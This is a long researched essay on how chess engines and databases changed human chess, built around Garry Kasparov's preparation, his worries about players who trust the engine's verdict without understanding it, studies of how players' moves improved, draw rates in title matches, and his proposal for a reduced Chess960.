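# Garry Kasparov on how chess engines changed human chess

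## How engines entered Kasparov's own preparation

Garry Kasparov, a grandmaster from Baku in Soviet Azerbaijan, won the world chess championship in 1985 at twenty-two, the youngest player to do so up to then. He lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, lost his title to Vladimir Kramnik in 2000, and retired in March 2005 while still the highest-rated player in the world. Over those twenty years, chess computers went from easy opponents to ones that the best humans struggled to draw against, and Kasparov has described the effects on human chess ever since.

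A chess database stores games people have played and retrieves them on request, while an engine, such as the free program Stockfish, chooses moves. The engine searches possible continuations and gives each resulting position a numerical evaluation, in units of roughly one pawn. The New Atlantis' *Can Chess Survive Artificial Intelligence?* gives +0.46 as an example of a small advantage for White and −2.00 as a decisive one for Black. Older engines, as Kasparov explained in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), assign a value to every piece and every feature of the position, add up the values, run through a few billion moves and add them up again. If the benefit of a sacrifice appears only after more moves than the engine has searched, the evaluation can be badly wrong.

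Opening preparation is the analysis of the first phase of the game that a player does at home and memorizes. Between top grandmasters it can cover fifteen moves or more. Its most valuable product is the novelty, a move that nobody has yet played in a known position, because the opponent has to find a reply with the clock running, while the player who prepared it has studied the position at leisure. The Elo rating measures playing strength, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. Kasparov's peak rating was 2851.

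### From notebooks to a single file

In a statement for ChessBase (2011), the German company whose database he had helped create, Kasparov recalled that in the 1970s he kept his ideas in notebooks and cut games out of magazines. The most prized source was the *Informant*, a printed collection of recent games. He also remembered Tigran Petrosian, a former world champion, complaining in the late 1970s, before players prepared with computers, that so much information and preparation was taking the beauty out of chess.

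Kasparov's first computer did not help his chess. The British firm Acorn, which sponsored his 1983 match in London against Viktor Korchnoi, gave him a home computer that his friends and cousins mostly used to play video games. He wanted a database of games he could search before meeting an opponent. Matthias Wüllenweber, a physics student, wrote a program for this and showed Kasparov the prototype in Basel in May 1986. The first finished version followed in January 1987, according to the company history that ChessBase (2011) published alongside an extract from Kasparov's 1987 autobiography.

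Kasparov tried the database that same month. In 1985 he had played eight members of a Hamburg club at once, with clocks, and lost 3½–4½, knowing almost nothing about most of them. For the rematch he had two days and a floppy disk. He found 192 of his opponents' games in about ten minutes, which he thought could have taken his trainers days with books, and won 7–1. The Spectator (1987) reported both scores. The database does not fully explain the improvement. ChessBase's *Forty Years Ago* notes that grandmaster Murray Chandler had left the Hamburg team by then and that Kasparov had the white pieces in every game of the rematch, although the company's own history calls the second team nominally the stronger.

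The autobiography also shows how the method worked without any engine. Before a similar event against the Swiss national team, Kasparov used a computer to find a crushing win by one of his opponents. Replaying the game, he noticed a defence that the loser had missed. He then steered that opponent into similar moves and used the defence himself.

After that, paper quickly disappeared from preparation. *Garry Kasparov on how it all started* (Friedel, 2017) reprints a passage from Kasparov's book *Deep Thinking* in which a photographer asks him to pose at a chessboard, but he has none with him because he was doing all his preparation on a twelve-pound laptop. Viswanathan Anand, who later became world champion, similarly told ChessBase that he could suddenly leave his encyclopaedias and tournament bulletins at home. By Kasparov's account, the internet then cut the useful life of a novelty from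 weeks or months to hours, because a move played in Moscow on Tuesday could turn up all over the world on Wednesday.

He also believes that the database ended careers. In 1990 the world's top hundred included more than twenty active players born before 1950, and by 1995 it included only seven. Kasparov concedes that he cannot prove the cause. Everyone in that group was already over forty in 1990, so age alone must explain a good part of the fall.

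### The first engines, 1993 to 1995

Kasparov told PC Gamer, in *Garry Kasparov, the greatest chess player in history*, that his team first tried an engine for the 1993 title match against Nigel Short, and that the engine was very primitive. In *Deep Thinking*, he likewise calls the engines of the early 1990s ugly, inhuman and of little use for serious training.

A game from the following year shows how Kasparov prepared when people still did nearly all the work. For the Short match, he studied a line of the French Defence with his friend Smbat Lputian, an expert on that opening, who pointed out a strong reply for Black. After Lputian left, Kasparov and another helper, Sergey Makarychev, worked out an answer to it. Short did not play the French in 1993, but he did in Amsterdam in May 1994, where he entered the line and lost. In his games collection *Garry Kasparov on Garry Kasparov*, Kasparov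 admits that after playing the key pawn advance on move 18, he thought the game was practically decided. When he checked the position with a computer years later, he found that the win was still a long way off and that Short had lost because he went wrong on the next move. The three grandmasters who had studied the line had missed a much better defence.

### Game 10 against Anand

For Kasparov, the turning point was a game in his title match with Anand at the World Trade Center in New York in September 1995. The first eight games were draws. Anand won the ninth, and Kasparov had White in the tenth the next day.

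The players repeated the sixth game of the match, an Open Variation of the Spanish, for thirteen moves. Then Kasparov deviated, as Hartston reported in *Chess* (1995). On move 14 he drew a bishop back to c2 and let Anand's queen take a pawn. On move 15 he put a knight on b3, which let the queen take the rook in the corner as well. Anand thought for more than 45 minutes. He exchanged knights and took the rook two moves later, but by then his queen was far from his king, which was still in the middle of the board. ChessBase's *Modern Classics* describes the sacrifices as a way to stop the king from castling.

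Kasparov's most damaging move was his 19th, when he offered a bishop on h6. If Black captures it, White's queen gives check on h5 and mates on f7 a move later. Anand brought his queen back to defend instead, and Kasparov's bishop captured its way through to the other rook. After the queens came off, White was a pawn ahead in a simple ending, and Anand resigned on move 38. Kasparov had spent five minutes on his first 21 moves. The pace startled spectators, according to Deseret News' *Kasparov zips to victory in 10th game*, and Hartston concluded that the game had been decided in advance in Kasparov's hotel suite.

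In ChessBase's *The Garry Kasparov Interview, part 2* (2005), Kasparov said that he thought of the rook sacrifice on a walk in Battery Park and that computers were too weak at the time, but that the machine did show him 19 Bh6. In 2011 he called the sacrifice the first novelty he had used after checking it with an engine. Later still, he told PC Gamer that he had only run some of the main lines "just to make sure". He consistently says the idea was his, but his accounts of the engine's share differ slightly, since finding 19 Bh6, a move to which Hartston gave two exclamation marks, is more than checking. He was recalling events from at least ten years earlier, and the difference probably doesn't matter much.

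The programs' strength makes his version plausible. In *Could a modern chess engine on a Pentium have defeated Kasparov* (2026), the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini estimates that the best engines for an ordinary 1996 desktop played at roughly 2300 Elo, some 500 points below Kasparov. Kasparov had little to learn about chess from a program at that level. But a sacrifice like this one leads to short sequences in which nearly every reply is forced, and a program that never overlooks a capture is useful there even if its general play is poor.

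### Overruling the number

Four years later, at Linares in 1999, Kasparov's preparation went against the engine, and he was right. He had Black against Kramnik. Mig Greengard, who interviewed him in 2005, said all the computers had Kramnik at +3, an advantage worth about a bishop or a knight, and White was breaking through the centre. Then Kasparov moved his king up, brought a rook down the board and sacrificed it, and the game was drawn. Both players had studied the line at home, but Kasparov had looked further, and Greengard put the total at 35 moves of preparation. Kasparov did not dispute the figure. He replied that at +3 the game is sometimes over and sometimes not, and that a player needs a sense of when to wait and look deeper.

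Kasparov dismissed as a myth the wider suggestion that his best games came from home preparation. His result at Linares partly supports him. Speelman noted in *Independent Pursuits* (1999) that Kasparov scored 10½ out of 14, two and a half points more than Kramnik and Anand. Home preparation alone could not account for a margin that large.

By the end of 2004 the work had grown again. After winning the Russian championship, Kasparov said that his preparation for the whole 2000 title match with Kramnik would no longer be enough for a single game (ChessBase's *The Titan speaks his mind*, 2004). He was now preparing for two or three hours before each game. Kasparov lost the 2000 match and has said that Kramnik was better prepared, so he was not comparing 2004 with the best preparation of 2000. He blamed the rapid growth of opening databases, which came partly from engines and partly from the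 number of games on file. A disk held six thousand games in 1987, and by 2004 he was speaking of several million.

Kasparov's own analysis had shrunk to one file. In ChessBase's *The Garry Kasparov Interview, Part 1* (2005), Greengard, who watched him open it in March 2005, reported that it held exactly 16,729 variations. Six years later, Kasparov recalled over 17,000 analyses. By then, players checked analysis with engines so routinely that it affected which openings they dared to play. Kasparov said very sharp lines were going out of fashion because nobody wanted to lose to an opponent's superior home analysis.

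### How far ahead the engines are

The Elo formula turns a rating difference into an expected score:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is a player's rating minus the opponent's, and E is the player's average number of points per game, with one for a win and a half for a draw. Equal players have d = 0 and expect 0.5. For a player rated 800 points above the opponent, the exponent is −2, so E = 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. The weaker player expects about one point from a hundred games, for instance two draws and 98 losses.

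In November 2026 Carlini put Stockfish at close to 3700, about 850 points above Kasparov's peak. The comparison is rough because humans earn their ratings against humans, engines earn theirs mostly against other engines, and the two now play too few serious games against each other to align the scales. Only a very large error would matter, though, since even a 600-point gap gives the engine an expected score of 0.97 per game under the Elo formula.

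Carlini also tested how much of this strength depends on modern hardware. He adapted Stockfish to run on a 200 MHz Pentium Pro with 64 megabytes of memory, a type of machine that went on sale weeks after Kasparov's game with Anand. At 30 seconds a move, it reached a rating of 3180, give or take 80. He estimated from the gains at shorter time limits that it would reach 3300 in a classical game, which lasts hours. That would mean scoring roughly nine points in ten against Kasparov at his 1996 rating. He attributes 720 of the 1,335 rating points that engines have gained since then to better programming and the rest to faster hardware. A mid-1990s desktop computer was therefore already fast enough to beat the world champion with better software.

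Kasparov did not expect computers to overtake the top humans so soon. Within weeks of retiring in 2005, he told Greengard that they were not yet better. He had drawn both of his 2003 matches, against Deep Fritz and Deep Junior, and thought these programs were better than Deep Blue except at the moments when he suspected it had human help. He argued that the test should be whether the best player could beat the machine on his best day, because no human can guarantee his best form every day of a long match. He thought the time when the best player would fail that test was "a long way away".

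In the 2010 essay, Kasparov wrote that computer superiority "had always been just a matter of time". He also wrote that a fifty-dollar program would by then crush most grandmasters, and that duels between champions and machines had held little interest after 2004. That date contradicts his 2005 interview, in which he expected the contest to continue for a long time. His remark about computer superiority does not strictly contradict the interview, since he could have thought the outcome certain but distant.

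The evidence Kasparov had in 2005 already suggested that humans were not keeping up with engines. In 1996, desktop engines were some 500 rating points weaker than he was. Seven years later, programs running on servers that anyone could buy drew matches with him. He took the draws as a sign that humans were keeping up, but the speed of the engines' improvement was more telling.

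## Players trained on engines

In the 2010 essay, Kasparov wrote mostly approvingly about children who had grown up with engines. He argued that a child with a home computer could play a top-level opponent and no longer needed a professional trainer from an early age, so countries with few coaches and little chess tradition could produce prodigies. His example was Magnus Carlsen of Norway, then nineteen, whom he was coaching. Carlsen became world champion in 2013.

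He also believed that engines had changed how these players judge a move. An engine's calculation takes no account of style or established theory, and he wrote that people who train with engines become "almost as free of dogma" as the engines, judging a move by whether it works. Much traditional advice consists of rules of thumb, such as getting the king to safety early, and every one of them fails in some positions. Players can now find these exceptions by repeatedly testing the rules against an engine. Before engines, they had to be bold enough to break the rules in their own games, and they lost many games in the process.

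### "The machine said so"

Kasparov sounded more worried when he spoke to PC Gamer around 2021, at the launch of his website Kasparovchess. Young players at his training sessions would give an instant verdict on a move, and when he asked why, they stared at him and answered, "Because the machine said so!" He compared the screen to a python looking at them, but said he was not pessimistic about the game. On 6 December 2025, he told chess teachers in New York that keeping the human ability to evaluate a position was "our top priority". In that speech, *Kasparov on Achieving Potential*, he said that top players he had worked with gave the same answer as the children.

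Kasparov described an evaluation that drops from +0.5 to −0.1 after a move, a loss of 0.6 of a pawn. The number is exact, but a player can't tell from it why the move was bad, since leaving a pawn without support and shutting a bishop out of play can both lower the evaluation by 0.6. A player who remembers only the number has learned about one position, and needs to know the reason to apply the lesson to a different one.

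Kasparov said he evaluates positions using "abstract categories", such as a weak spot or the activity of his pieces, rather than numbers. Each category suggests a plan. If the opponent has a weak pawn, a player attacks it and then creates a second weakness elsewhere so that the defenders cannot cover both. He fears that players who never learned these categories will have no concepts to reason with during a game, when they cannot consult an engine.

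An engine displays the moves it expects along with its evaluation, so a student can often work out the reason for the evaluation. If a move loses a knight, the expected line shows the loss at once. But a weak pawn may survive for fifteen moves before anyone captures it, and a student who has never learned about weak pawns will struggle to see what connects those moves. Kasparov's complaint is most convincing for faults that take this long to punish.

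It also seems to conflict with his 2010 essay. The idea that a pawn is weak is doctrine, and a pupil who judges a move only by whether it works is doing what the essay praised. The two texts could be reconciled if seeing an engine break a rule teaches something to players who already know the rule but not to beginners. Kasparov did not draw that distinction in either text.

Kasparov used Carlsen as his example on both occasions. He worked with Carlsen for more than a year in 2009 and early 2010, and told the teachers that Carlsen was probably the only top player he had seen who could easily separate himself from the screen. Carlsen decided on the right move and then checked it with the computer, as one might with a calculator. Later, Carlsen seems to have learned from a machine rather than only checking his moves with it. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) quotes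 him as saying in 2019 that AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, had made him "a very different player in terms of style". AlphaZero did not exist when Kasparov was coaching him, so both accounts may be right for their time.

Kasparov advises everyone else to come up with their own ideas, even if these are only suggestions, and let the computer develop them. He wants players to analyse on a real board and write down their reasons. He also recommends studying endgames. Databases now hold perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces, and he thinks players have forgotten things that his generation learned as children.

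Kasparov offered his own career as the model. He told the teachers that "not a single idea" he ever used came from anyone else, and at his last training camps in Croatia his coaches had computers while he had only a board. But he had once done all his preparation on a laptop, and though the rook sacrifice against Anand was his own idea, he had credited the machine with 19 Bh6. His career therefore doesn't test the advice, which may well be good.

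### Anand on the same change

Anand, who won five world titles, describes the same history with less regret. He told Lichess in 2026 that as a young man he assumed any Soviet opponent knew more than he did, and that a group that specialized in an opening could keep its advantage there for years. Engines have "flattened" these advantages. He roughly estimates that a player who follows the engine in an unfamiliar opening is now "60% of the way". The Soviet grandmaster Efim Geller was said to need about six months to learn a new opening. Anand thinks a player could now learn the moves in two hours, but would still have to learn the subtleties.

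He told ChessBase (2026) that the best players now stand out because they understand a few things really well and know when to apply them. He called young players "natives of this world". He also advised people to search a database for positions with a similar structure and study how the pieces usually work in them. This resembles Kasparov's abstract categories, except that the student learns them from a computer.

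The two men agree about what a strong player needs but differ over whether computers get in the way of learning it. On that point, Kasparov relies on what his pupils say. He has taught talented children regularly since 2005 and counted sixteen grandmasters among them by 2021. But he doesn't compare them with children who learned before engines, and a child in 1975 might have answered by citing a book.

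### Younger grandmasters

Kasparov's best-known evidence for the first claim is the age at which players become grandmasters. A player today needs a rating of 2500 and three norms to earn the title. A norm is a tournament result at the level of a 2600-rated player over at least nine games, against a suitable mix of opponents.

| Year | Youngest grandmaster | Age |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Bobby Fischer, United States | 15 years, 6 months |
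| 1991 | Judit Polgar, Hungary | 15 years, 4 months |
| 1994 | Peter Leko, Hungary | 14 years, 4 months |
| 1997 | Étienne Bacrot, France | 14 years, 2 months |
| 1997 | Ruslan Ponomariov, Ukraine | 14 years |
| 1999 | Bu Xiangzhi, China | 13 years, 10 months |
| 2002 | Sergey Karjakin, Ukraine | 12 years, 7 months |
| 2021 | Abhimanyu Mishra, United States | 12 years, 4 months |

Kasparov wrote in 2010 that players had broken the record for youngest grandmaster twenty times since 1991, but they had broken it five times. He was probably counting everyone who had become a grandmaster at a younger age than Fischer.

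The dates fit databases and the internet better than strong engines. The record age for becoming a grandmaster dropped by two years and nine months between 1991 and 2002, and by Kasparov's account the engines of the early 1990s were of little use for serious training. Engines have since become far stronger than any human, yet Mishra beat Karjakin's record by only 66 days, according to FIDE's *Abhimanyu Mishra is the youngest Grandmaster in history*. In the essay, Kasparov credits databases for the falling ages, because they let a teenager absorb in a few years the patterns that used to take much longer to learn.

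The record for youngest grandmaster may also be nearing a floor, since even a gifted child needs time to play the tournaments. Ten of the seventeen players who became grandmasters before turning fourteen have done so since 2018. Four of the seventeen are from India, and Norway and Turkey have one each, which supports Kasparov's point about countries without many coaches.

Other things changed too, and *The Youngest Chess Grandmasters In History*, a list on Chess.com, mentions regular tournaments and government support alongside the wealth of information. Mishra earned all three norms in Budapest between April and June 2021, Scroll.in reported, so he could try again within weeks whenever he fell short. Argentina's Faustino Oro came close to the record at the Aeroflot Open in 2026 but lost in the last round, according to FIDE's *Faustino Oro, the 'Messi of chess,' becomes second-youngest GM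 in history*. Because one lost game can decide the record, it is a poor measure of how well a generation plays. Oro got the title that May at 12 years, 6 months and 26 days, under newer rules that require at least one norm from an open tournament, Crowther (2026) reported in *Sardinia World Chess Festival 2026 (9)*. In October, Roman Shogdzhiev of Russia, aged eleven, was one norm short with eight months left to beat Mishra, according to ChessBase's *Second GM norm puts 11-year-old Shogdzhiev on course for historic achievement* (2026).

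### Better moves

Researchers can measure play more directly by comparing each move with a modern engine's top choice. In *Life Cycle Patterns of Cognitive Performance over the Long Run*, Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020) did this for some 24,000 games played by world champions and their opponents over about 125 years. Players got better over the whole period, and their best years came earlier in life.

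The shift toward younger ages followed players' birth years rather than the years in which they played. This fits the idea that people benefit most from tools they grow up with, since computers that helped everyone equally would have improved older players as much as younger ones. Strittmatter and colleagues suggest that the reason is greater experience, possibly from digital training, but they don't isolate computers as the cause. Play was improving long before anyone had a computer, though Medical Xpress (2020) noted a sharp rise in the 1990s. It also reported that modern professionals play many more games than their predecessors did.

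Bilalić and colleagues studied recent decades more closely, using over 11.6 million decisions by elite players. They followed the top twenty from 1985 to 2021 and compared them with other groups, including the best players under twenty. Most players improved steadily, whatever their age. Only the youngest top players made a marked jump in the late 1990s, when powerful home computers and the internet arrived together. The neural-network engines of the late 2010s had not significantly affected the best players by 2021.

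In Go, similar engines had a clearer effect. Bilalić and colleagues describe research by Shin and colleagues on Korean players whose army service kept them from using the new engines. These players did not improve significantly, while those with access did. This comparison is much stronger evidence of cause and effect than anything in the records of elite chess.

All these measurements share a weakness, because players learn from engines and are then graded by them. *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, a study of 215,000 moves by professional-level players, acknowledges that engine evaluations are an imperfect measure but defends using them because engines are so much stronger than people. That is a fair defence for measuring the quality of moves. But a player who has memorized twenty engine moves will score well on all twenty without needing to understand any of them, unless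 the researchers exclude prepared moves.

Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, used only game results, without engine analysis. They had 3.9 million classical games from 2015 to 2023, most of them by players far below grandmaster level. An improvement that everyone shares doesn't show up in ratings, because the Elo formula uses only the difference between two players' ratings, but it can show up in the draw rate, since stronger players draw more often. The draw rate rose from about 24 percent before the pandemic to about 28 percent after it, and by a similar amount when the same two players met again with the same colours. Judged by draws, a player rated 2000 after the pandemic resembled one rated 2144 before it, and a player rated 1700 resembled one rated 1906.

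Stockfish added a neural network in September 2020, and Ben-Moshe and Genesove consider better engines the most likely cause. But they could not observe who used an engine. The pandemic also kept people away from tournaments for a year and a half, and many may have practised online. Ben-Moshe and Genesove also report a close fit for wins and losses, but this adds little to the evidence from draws. If two players' expected scores stay the same, each additional draw must replace half a win for White and half a win for Black. Safer openings could also produce more draws without any gain in skill.

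### Practice against a machine

*Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) comes closest to testing Kasparov's claim about an opponent at home. Chess computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977 but reached Soviet players only after 1989, so the researchers could compare how each group's results changed when the machines arrived. Their working paper covers more than 50,000 players and 1.6 million tournament games between 1970 and 2000, while their summary of the published study gives over 20,000 players and 500,000 games.

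Western players improved after 1977, and Soviet players partly caught up after 1989. Several details suggest that computers were the cause. The early machines were better opponents for someone playing White, and people improved more with White than with Black. Only players weaker than the machines of their day gained. Players with few chess events nearby gained the most, as one would expect from Kasparov's argument about countries without coaches.

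The study also found that players with access to computers were worse at exploiting an opponent's blunder. Gaessler and Piezunka explain that machines don't lose concentration, so people who practised against them saw fewer human mistakes. This is the closest to hard evidence that training with machines can weaken a skill, but Kasparov has a different skill in mind. The players in the study had to find their own moves against a computer, while his pupils were reading answers off a screen.

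### Learning from AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested whether strong players can learn ideas from an engine's moves without any explanation in words. They searched AlphaZero's neural network for patterns of activity that accompany particular plans. They kept the patterns that carried information absent from human games and that a second AI system could learn from. They then gave four grandmasters, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800, positions chosen to illustrate each idea.

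Each of the four grandmasters first tried to solve a set of positions, then saw AlphaZero's lines for them, and finally tried new positions built on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The grandmasters' scores rose from 0 to 42 percent, from 33 to 58, from 25 to 42 and from 38 to 44.

Each test had only twelve positions, or sixteen for the fourth player, so these gains are small in absolute terms. The fourth player solved just one more position after the lesson than before. Together the four players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. No group took both tests without the lesson in between, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty of the positions may have varied.

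In one position AlphaZero attacked a knight with its bishop, provoked a pawn move, and then retreated the bishop to the square where a grandmaster had wanted to put it immediately. After seeing the line, the grandmaster explained, without being told, that the advanced pawn would give White something to attack later. In another position AlphaZero advanced a pawn in front of its own king, which the grandmaster called "not natural". Kasparov had praised such breaches of dogma in 2010, and a strong player could explain the reasons for them. The lessons did not always work. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson and missed a related one afterwards, and several mentioned the right move in their notes but chose another.

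### How to test Kasparov's fear

Kasparov's claim about access is much better supported than his others. Chess computers helped people who had few opponents nearby, and the youngest top players gained most when home computers and the internet spread. The evidence for his claim about dogma is thinner, but the AlphaZero experiment suggests that grandmasters can learn unorthodox ideas from a machine. There is little evidence for his fear about lost understanding beyond his own experience as a teacher. Players' moves have improved, which is evidence against a large loss of playing strength, although better preparation could be hiding a smaller one. Players may also understand as much as ever and have just stopped putting it into words.

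Researchers could use existing games for a first check of whether move quality falls more sharply just after preparation ends for players who grew up with engines than it did for earlier generations at the same rating. The comparison would be rough, because preparation now ends later and often in harder positions.

A better test would be an experiment in which juniors of similar strength spend a season analysing their own games in one of two randomly assigned ways, with the same coaches and hours. Half would switch the engine on immediately. The others would follow Kasparov's advice, working on a board and writing down their reasons before looking at the screen. Everyone would then solve pairs of positions that look alike but differ in one detail, such as whether a rook can get back to defend a weak pawn, so that the right move in one is a mistake in the other. Players who know why a move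 works should notice the difference, while those who have learned only the engine's verdict should tend to play the same move in both. If the players who started with the engine did as well as the others, Kasparov's fear would be hard to sustain, even if they still justified their moves by citing the engine.

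## Memorized openings, draws and the case for Chess960

Kasparov told ChessBase that by 2005, fear of an opponent's home analysis was driving players from sharp openings to slow Spanish games, where computers made less difference. He said anyone who wanted to keep playing sharp lines had to work as hard as he had on the Najdorf, a combative variation of the Sicilian Defence. A sharp position often has only one good move, and a player who has forgotten it may be lost three moves later. An opponent gains little from being better prepared in a slow position, where several moves are about equally good. Kasparov blamed the shift on the limits of human memory as well as on computers.

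The later trend fits his description, though fear may not be the reason for it. By 2021 the best players were answering 1.e4 more often with 1...e5, which can lead to the Spanish, than with the Sicilian. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helped write the engine Komodo, attributes this to new analysis that favoured Black after 1...e5 and White against the Sicilian.

Sharp openings can also lead to draws once players have analysed them far enough. In the Marshall Attack, a branch of the Spanish, Black gives up a pawn for an attack and often aims for an endgame that can be drawn despite the missing pawn. In 2007 two grandmasters concluded that the main line of the Poisoned Pawn, one of the sharpest branches of the Najdorf, is a draw by perpetual check, in which one side can keep giving check forever. White players later revived the line with a different tenth move.

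### The fear of draws before computers

"Draw death" is the feared state in which top players know so much that nearly every game is drawn. When Kasparov discusses reforming the opening in his interviews of 2004, 2005 and 2009, he complains about the volume of theory and the lack of room for new ideas, but doesn't use the phrase "draw death". He does seem to accept that perfect play leads to a draw. The chess writer John Watson remembers him telling reporters after a last-round game, "Well, chess is a draw."

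That premise dates back to at least 1842. *Chess Draws*, by the historian Edward Winter, quotes an English book from that year which argued that every perfectly played game would be drawn, so the wins and losses of the day's best players showed that better players were possible. In 1889 the world champion Wilhelm Steinitz wrote that all experts agreed that perfect play leads to a draw. That same year, after the *New York Sun* criticized two masters for drawing their play-off games in New York, they drew the last game as well.

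The best-known warning of what Friedel (2025) calls "draw death" came from José Raúl Capablanca, world champion from 1921 to 1927. Friedel's *Capablanca and the question of draws* reprints his account of the Moscow tournament of 1925, where he came third. Capablanca wrote that he could no longer understand how he could lose a game if he only wanted a draw. He said that even second-rank players were becoming nearly invincible through "encyclopaedic knowledge", and that his young rival Alexander Alekhine knew every tournament game of the previous 25 years. He wrote that chess might come to resemble draughts, and proposed a larger board with two new pieces, one combining the moves of bishop and knight and the other those of rook and knight.

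Two years later Alekhine beat him six times and took his title. Their 34-game match also had 25 draws, so it gave some support to both sides of the argument.

### How often the best players draw

Draws became much more common long before computers. W. F. Streeter examined 5,598 tournament games and found that 14 percent were drawn between 1851 and 1878, 32 percent between 1881 and 1914, and 37 percent between 1919 and 1932. Players rated 2500 or more drew 55 percent of their games from 1999 to 2002, and those rated above 2750 drew more than 70 percent in 2017 and 2018. These groups are not directly comparable, since stronger players draw more often whatever openings they choose.

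World championship matches offer a better comparison, because they nearly always pair two of the strongest players of their day.

| Match | Classical games | Draws | Share drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capablanca–Alekhine, 1927 | 34 | 25 | 74% |
| Karpov–Kasparov, five matches, 1984–90 | 144 | 104 | 72% |
| Kasparov–Kramnik, 2000 | 15 | 13 | 87% |
| Carlsen–Caruana, 2018 | 12 | 12 | 100% |
| Carlsen–Nepomniachtchi, 2021 | 11 | 7 | 64% |
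| Nepomniachtchi–Ding, 2023 | 14 | 8 | 57% |
| Ding–Gukesh, 2024 | 14 | 9 | 64% |
| Gukesh–Sindarov, 2026, after ten games | 10 | 8 | 80% |

From 2018 to game 10 of the 2026 match, players drew 44 of 61 title games, or 72 percent. Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov drew at the same rate in the 1980s, before Kasparov's team had used an engine. The 2018 match did look like draw death, a state where nobody wins, and Magnus Carlsen kept his title only in the rapid tie-break. But the 61 games together, though too few to rule out a moderate change, show no sign that engines have pushed title matches toward that state.

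ChessBase's *World Championship Game 10* (2026) reported that Javokhir Sindarov led the champion, Gukesh Dommaraju, by two points with four games left in their 2026 match in Geneva. After four draws, Sindarov had won the fifth game when Gukesh offered a queen trade that led to a lost rook ending, according to ChessBase's *World Championship Game 5* (2026). That mistake had little to do with the opening, and neither did Ding Liren's in the final game of the 2024 match, when he lost his title with a rook move in an ending he could have drawn.

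Players evidently still play sharp openings, even with the world title at stake. Sindarov won the sixth game in 25 moves with Black. He chose the Hyperaccelerated Dragon, a sharp form of the Sicilian, and gave up a rook for a minor piece on move 13. ChessBase's *World Championship Game 6* (2026) mentions comparisons with Kasparov's attacking style.

Kasparov has also argued that draws depend on what the players want. At the 2004 Russian championship, 26 of the 55 games had a winner. He called this "quite fantastic" in an interview with the Russian website Chess Pro that ChessBase published in translation. He said the direct cause was Vladimir Kramnik's absence, and added that nobody had come to draw with the black pieces.

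The result was less unusual than he thought. The other 29 games were draws, or 53 percent, compared with 55 percent among players of grandmaster strength in the preceding years. That difference is too small to be meaningful in 55 games. Kramnik's absence can't have mattered much either. He would have added eleven games, and even if he had drawn them all and the other results had stayed the same, the share of games with a winner would have dropped only from 47 to 39 percent. The field was also uneven, which makes wins more likely. Kasparov, rated 2813, faced several opponents rated 150 to 200 points lower.

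A will to win may not reduce the number of draws. In a 1956 letter reprinted by Winter, the chess writer Wolfgang Heidenfeld pointed out that a player wants to win the tournament, and a safe draw is sometimes the best way to do that.

### Games played with engines

In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and the international federation lets them consult engines. Between 2010 and 2013, 82 percent of 1,512 games in the world championship finals and the stage below them ended in draws. By 2019, the draw rate in top events had reached 97 percent. Organizers of matches between engines make the programs start from preselected openings because otherwise nearly every game would also be a draw.

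Draw death has therefore more or less arrived where engines help with every move. A classical game between people also begins with engine-checked moves if both players know their preparation. Once the preparation ends, they have to find their own moves with the clock running, and they still make enough mistakes to lose. Longer preparation leaves less of the game in which to make those mistakes, which is the best argument for worrying about draw death in human chess.

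None of this depends on solving chess, which would mean proving the result of perfect play from the starting position. In the 2010 essay, Kasparov wrote that chess is far too complex to solve. Winter quotes an estimate by William Hartston of 10^120 possible games, against about 10^80 atoms in the universe. A proof would not have to examine every game, and researchers proved in 2007 that draughts is a draw. But the complete chess databases cover only positions with up to seven pieces, and a game starts with 32. Kasparov will probably be right for a long time, though correspondence players already draw almost every game without a solution.

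Some reformers would change the scoring instead of the opening. At Monte Carlo in 1901, players who drew got a quarter of a point each and replayed the game for the remaining half point. Others have proposed three points for a win and one for a draw. Kaufman objects that Black starts slightly worse and should be proud of a draw, so the rule would punish good defence. Faster games would also reduce draws by producing more mistakes, but Kasparov disliked that remedy, saying in 2004 that nobody closes the opera houses just because more people go to jazz concerts.

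### 960 starting positions

Bobby Fischer, the American who became world champion in 1972, wanted to get rid of memorized openings. In the game he devised, now called Chess960, the pawns start on their usual squares and the pieces behind them are shuffled, with Black's pieces mirroring White's. The bishops must start on squares of opposite colours, and the king must start between the rooks so that castling remains possible on both sides. After castling, the king and rook stand on the same squares as in ordinary chess, wherever they began.

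The number of positions follows from placing the pieces one kind at a time:

- One bishop goes on any of the four light squares of the back rank and the other on any of the four dark ones, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 arrangements.
- The queen takes any of the six squares left.
- The two identical knights take two of the remaining five squares, which they can do in 10 ways.
- The last three squares must hold a rook, the king and a rook in that order, so there is only 1 way to fill them.

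There are 16 × 6 × 10 × 1 = 960 starting positions, including the traditional one, which is number 518. A player who spent one hour on each would need 960 hours, or 24 forty-hour weeks, and would still learn very little about any of them.

### One position a year

Kasparov wanted to keep some of that work. Asked in 2004 whether Chess960 was the future, he said he didn't know, but he described an idea he had heard from a debate in Germany, which was to keep only 20 or 30 of the positions and play one of them for a whole year. He said about 95 percent of the 960 were "poison to your eyes", which would leave 48. With a new position, the first new ideas would come on the fourth or fifth move. A year later, the accumulated theory would be worthless, because moving one piece changes everything. He described a reform of this kind as "the call of our times".

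He repeated the proposal to ChessBase in 2005, saying that a year of analysis would reach only move four or five. He wanted classical chess and its title to continue alongside it. By November 2009 he wanted no more than 15 to 20 positions and expected five or six moves of theory. He also objected more bluntly to full randomization, saying in Lam's (2010) interview, *Bisik-Bisik with Garry Kasparov*, that it was an insult to give players a ridiculous position and three minutes to prepare. He argued that chess is partly research and that it was nonsense to call the removal of all research "purity".

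His estimate of how far theory would get in a year now looks much too low. If a player can learn the moves of a new opening in two hours, as Anand thinks, a professional team with a year to study a single starting position could go far beyond move five, and competition would give each player a strong reason to do so. Changing the position every year would remove the advantage of those who had studied for decades, but players would probably still spend much of the year memorizing. If the organizers reused the positions after twenty years, players could also reuse their old preparation.

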